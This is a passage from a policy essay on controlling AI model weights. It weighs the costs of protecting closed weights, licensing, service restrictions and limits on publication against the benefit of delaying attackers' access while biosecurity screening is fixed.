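The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind leading AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Training a leading model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a country can adapt an open-weight model to its own languages for less than $10 million and run capable models on its own computers for tens to low hundreds of millions. Singapore's national model, for example, builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

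If a government controlled only closed weights, poorer countries could keep using open models and foreign services. But they could not hold their own copies of the best models, so a foreign company or government could cut off their access to them. A country that produces these models could also attach political conditions to access. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

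Restricting publication would affect these countries much more. If only American developers stopped publishing, these countries could still turn to Chinese models, as Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts. If China stopped as well, they would have to keep using older models or pay for a service someone else controlled.

### Which control causes which cost?

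Critics often treat these costs as objections to controlling weights in general, but most of them follow from particular measures.

| Measure | Main costs | Who bears them |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding closed weights against theft | Security spending, staff vetting, slower research | Mostly developers |
| Licensing copies sent abroad | Fewer local hosts, delays for testers | Foreign partners, laboratories and governments |
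| Restricting foreign use of a service | Sudden loss of access and trust | Customers and defenders abroad, foreign staff |
| Restricting publication | Fewer models to study and adapt | Researchers, small companies, poorer countries |

The June directive imposed the third measure. A control on only the weights file would not have stopped a French company from using Fable 5, though it could have stopped the company from hosting a copy. Security rules would have affected the company's access only if they were so strict that the developer had to take the model offline.

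### Are a few months worth having?

The best argument for delay is that testing a closed model shows early what public models will soon be able to do. If tests show that it can design DNA that evades suppliers' screening, the suppliers can start fixing the screening before attackers have the model. Bloomfield and colleagues note that international researchers have already found and helped to patch such weaknesses.

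How much the delay helps depends on how long the fix takes. Suppose that without controls, thieves would take the weights after one month, and that a public model catches up after four. The table uses illustrative repair times to compare how long attackers would have a model this capable before the fix is ready.

| Time needed for the defence | Exposure without protection | Exposure with protection | Reduction |
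|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | None | 100% |
| 12 months | 11 months | 8 months | 27% |
| 5 years | 59 months | 56 months | 5% |

A few months' delay could therefore help a great deal with updating screening software, but very little with developing and stockpiling vaccines. There is little public evidence on how long the most useful biological defences would take. But an epidemic could kill enormous numbers of people, so even a modest reduction in exposure would justify considerable spending on security. The benefit depends on governments and suppliers starting work as soon as they receive the warning.

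Opponents reply that controls would impose new duties on a developer that tests its model honestly and reports a dangerous result, while a competitor that never tests could still release its model. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that years of denying China advanced chips failed to give the United States a lasting lead and may have encouraged Chinese companies to build cheaper, open alternatives. On this view, controls on models would repeat the mistake, and American companies would also lose customers.

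This is a strong argument against restricting services, and against restricting publication in one country while others keep publishing. It is much weaker against guarding closed weights. A competitor's later release shortens the period in which protection matters, but it doesn't help an attacker during that period. The developer also keeps its customers, because they don't need the weights to use the model.

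The argument becomes decisive once a public model offers the same help with weapons. With a lag of about four months, officials would have to test public models for this several times a year.
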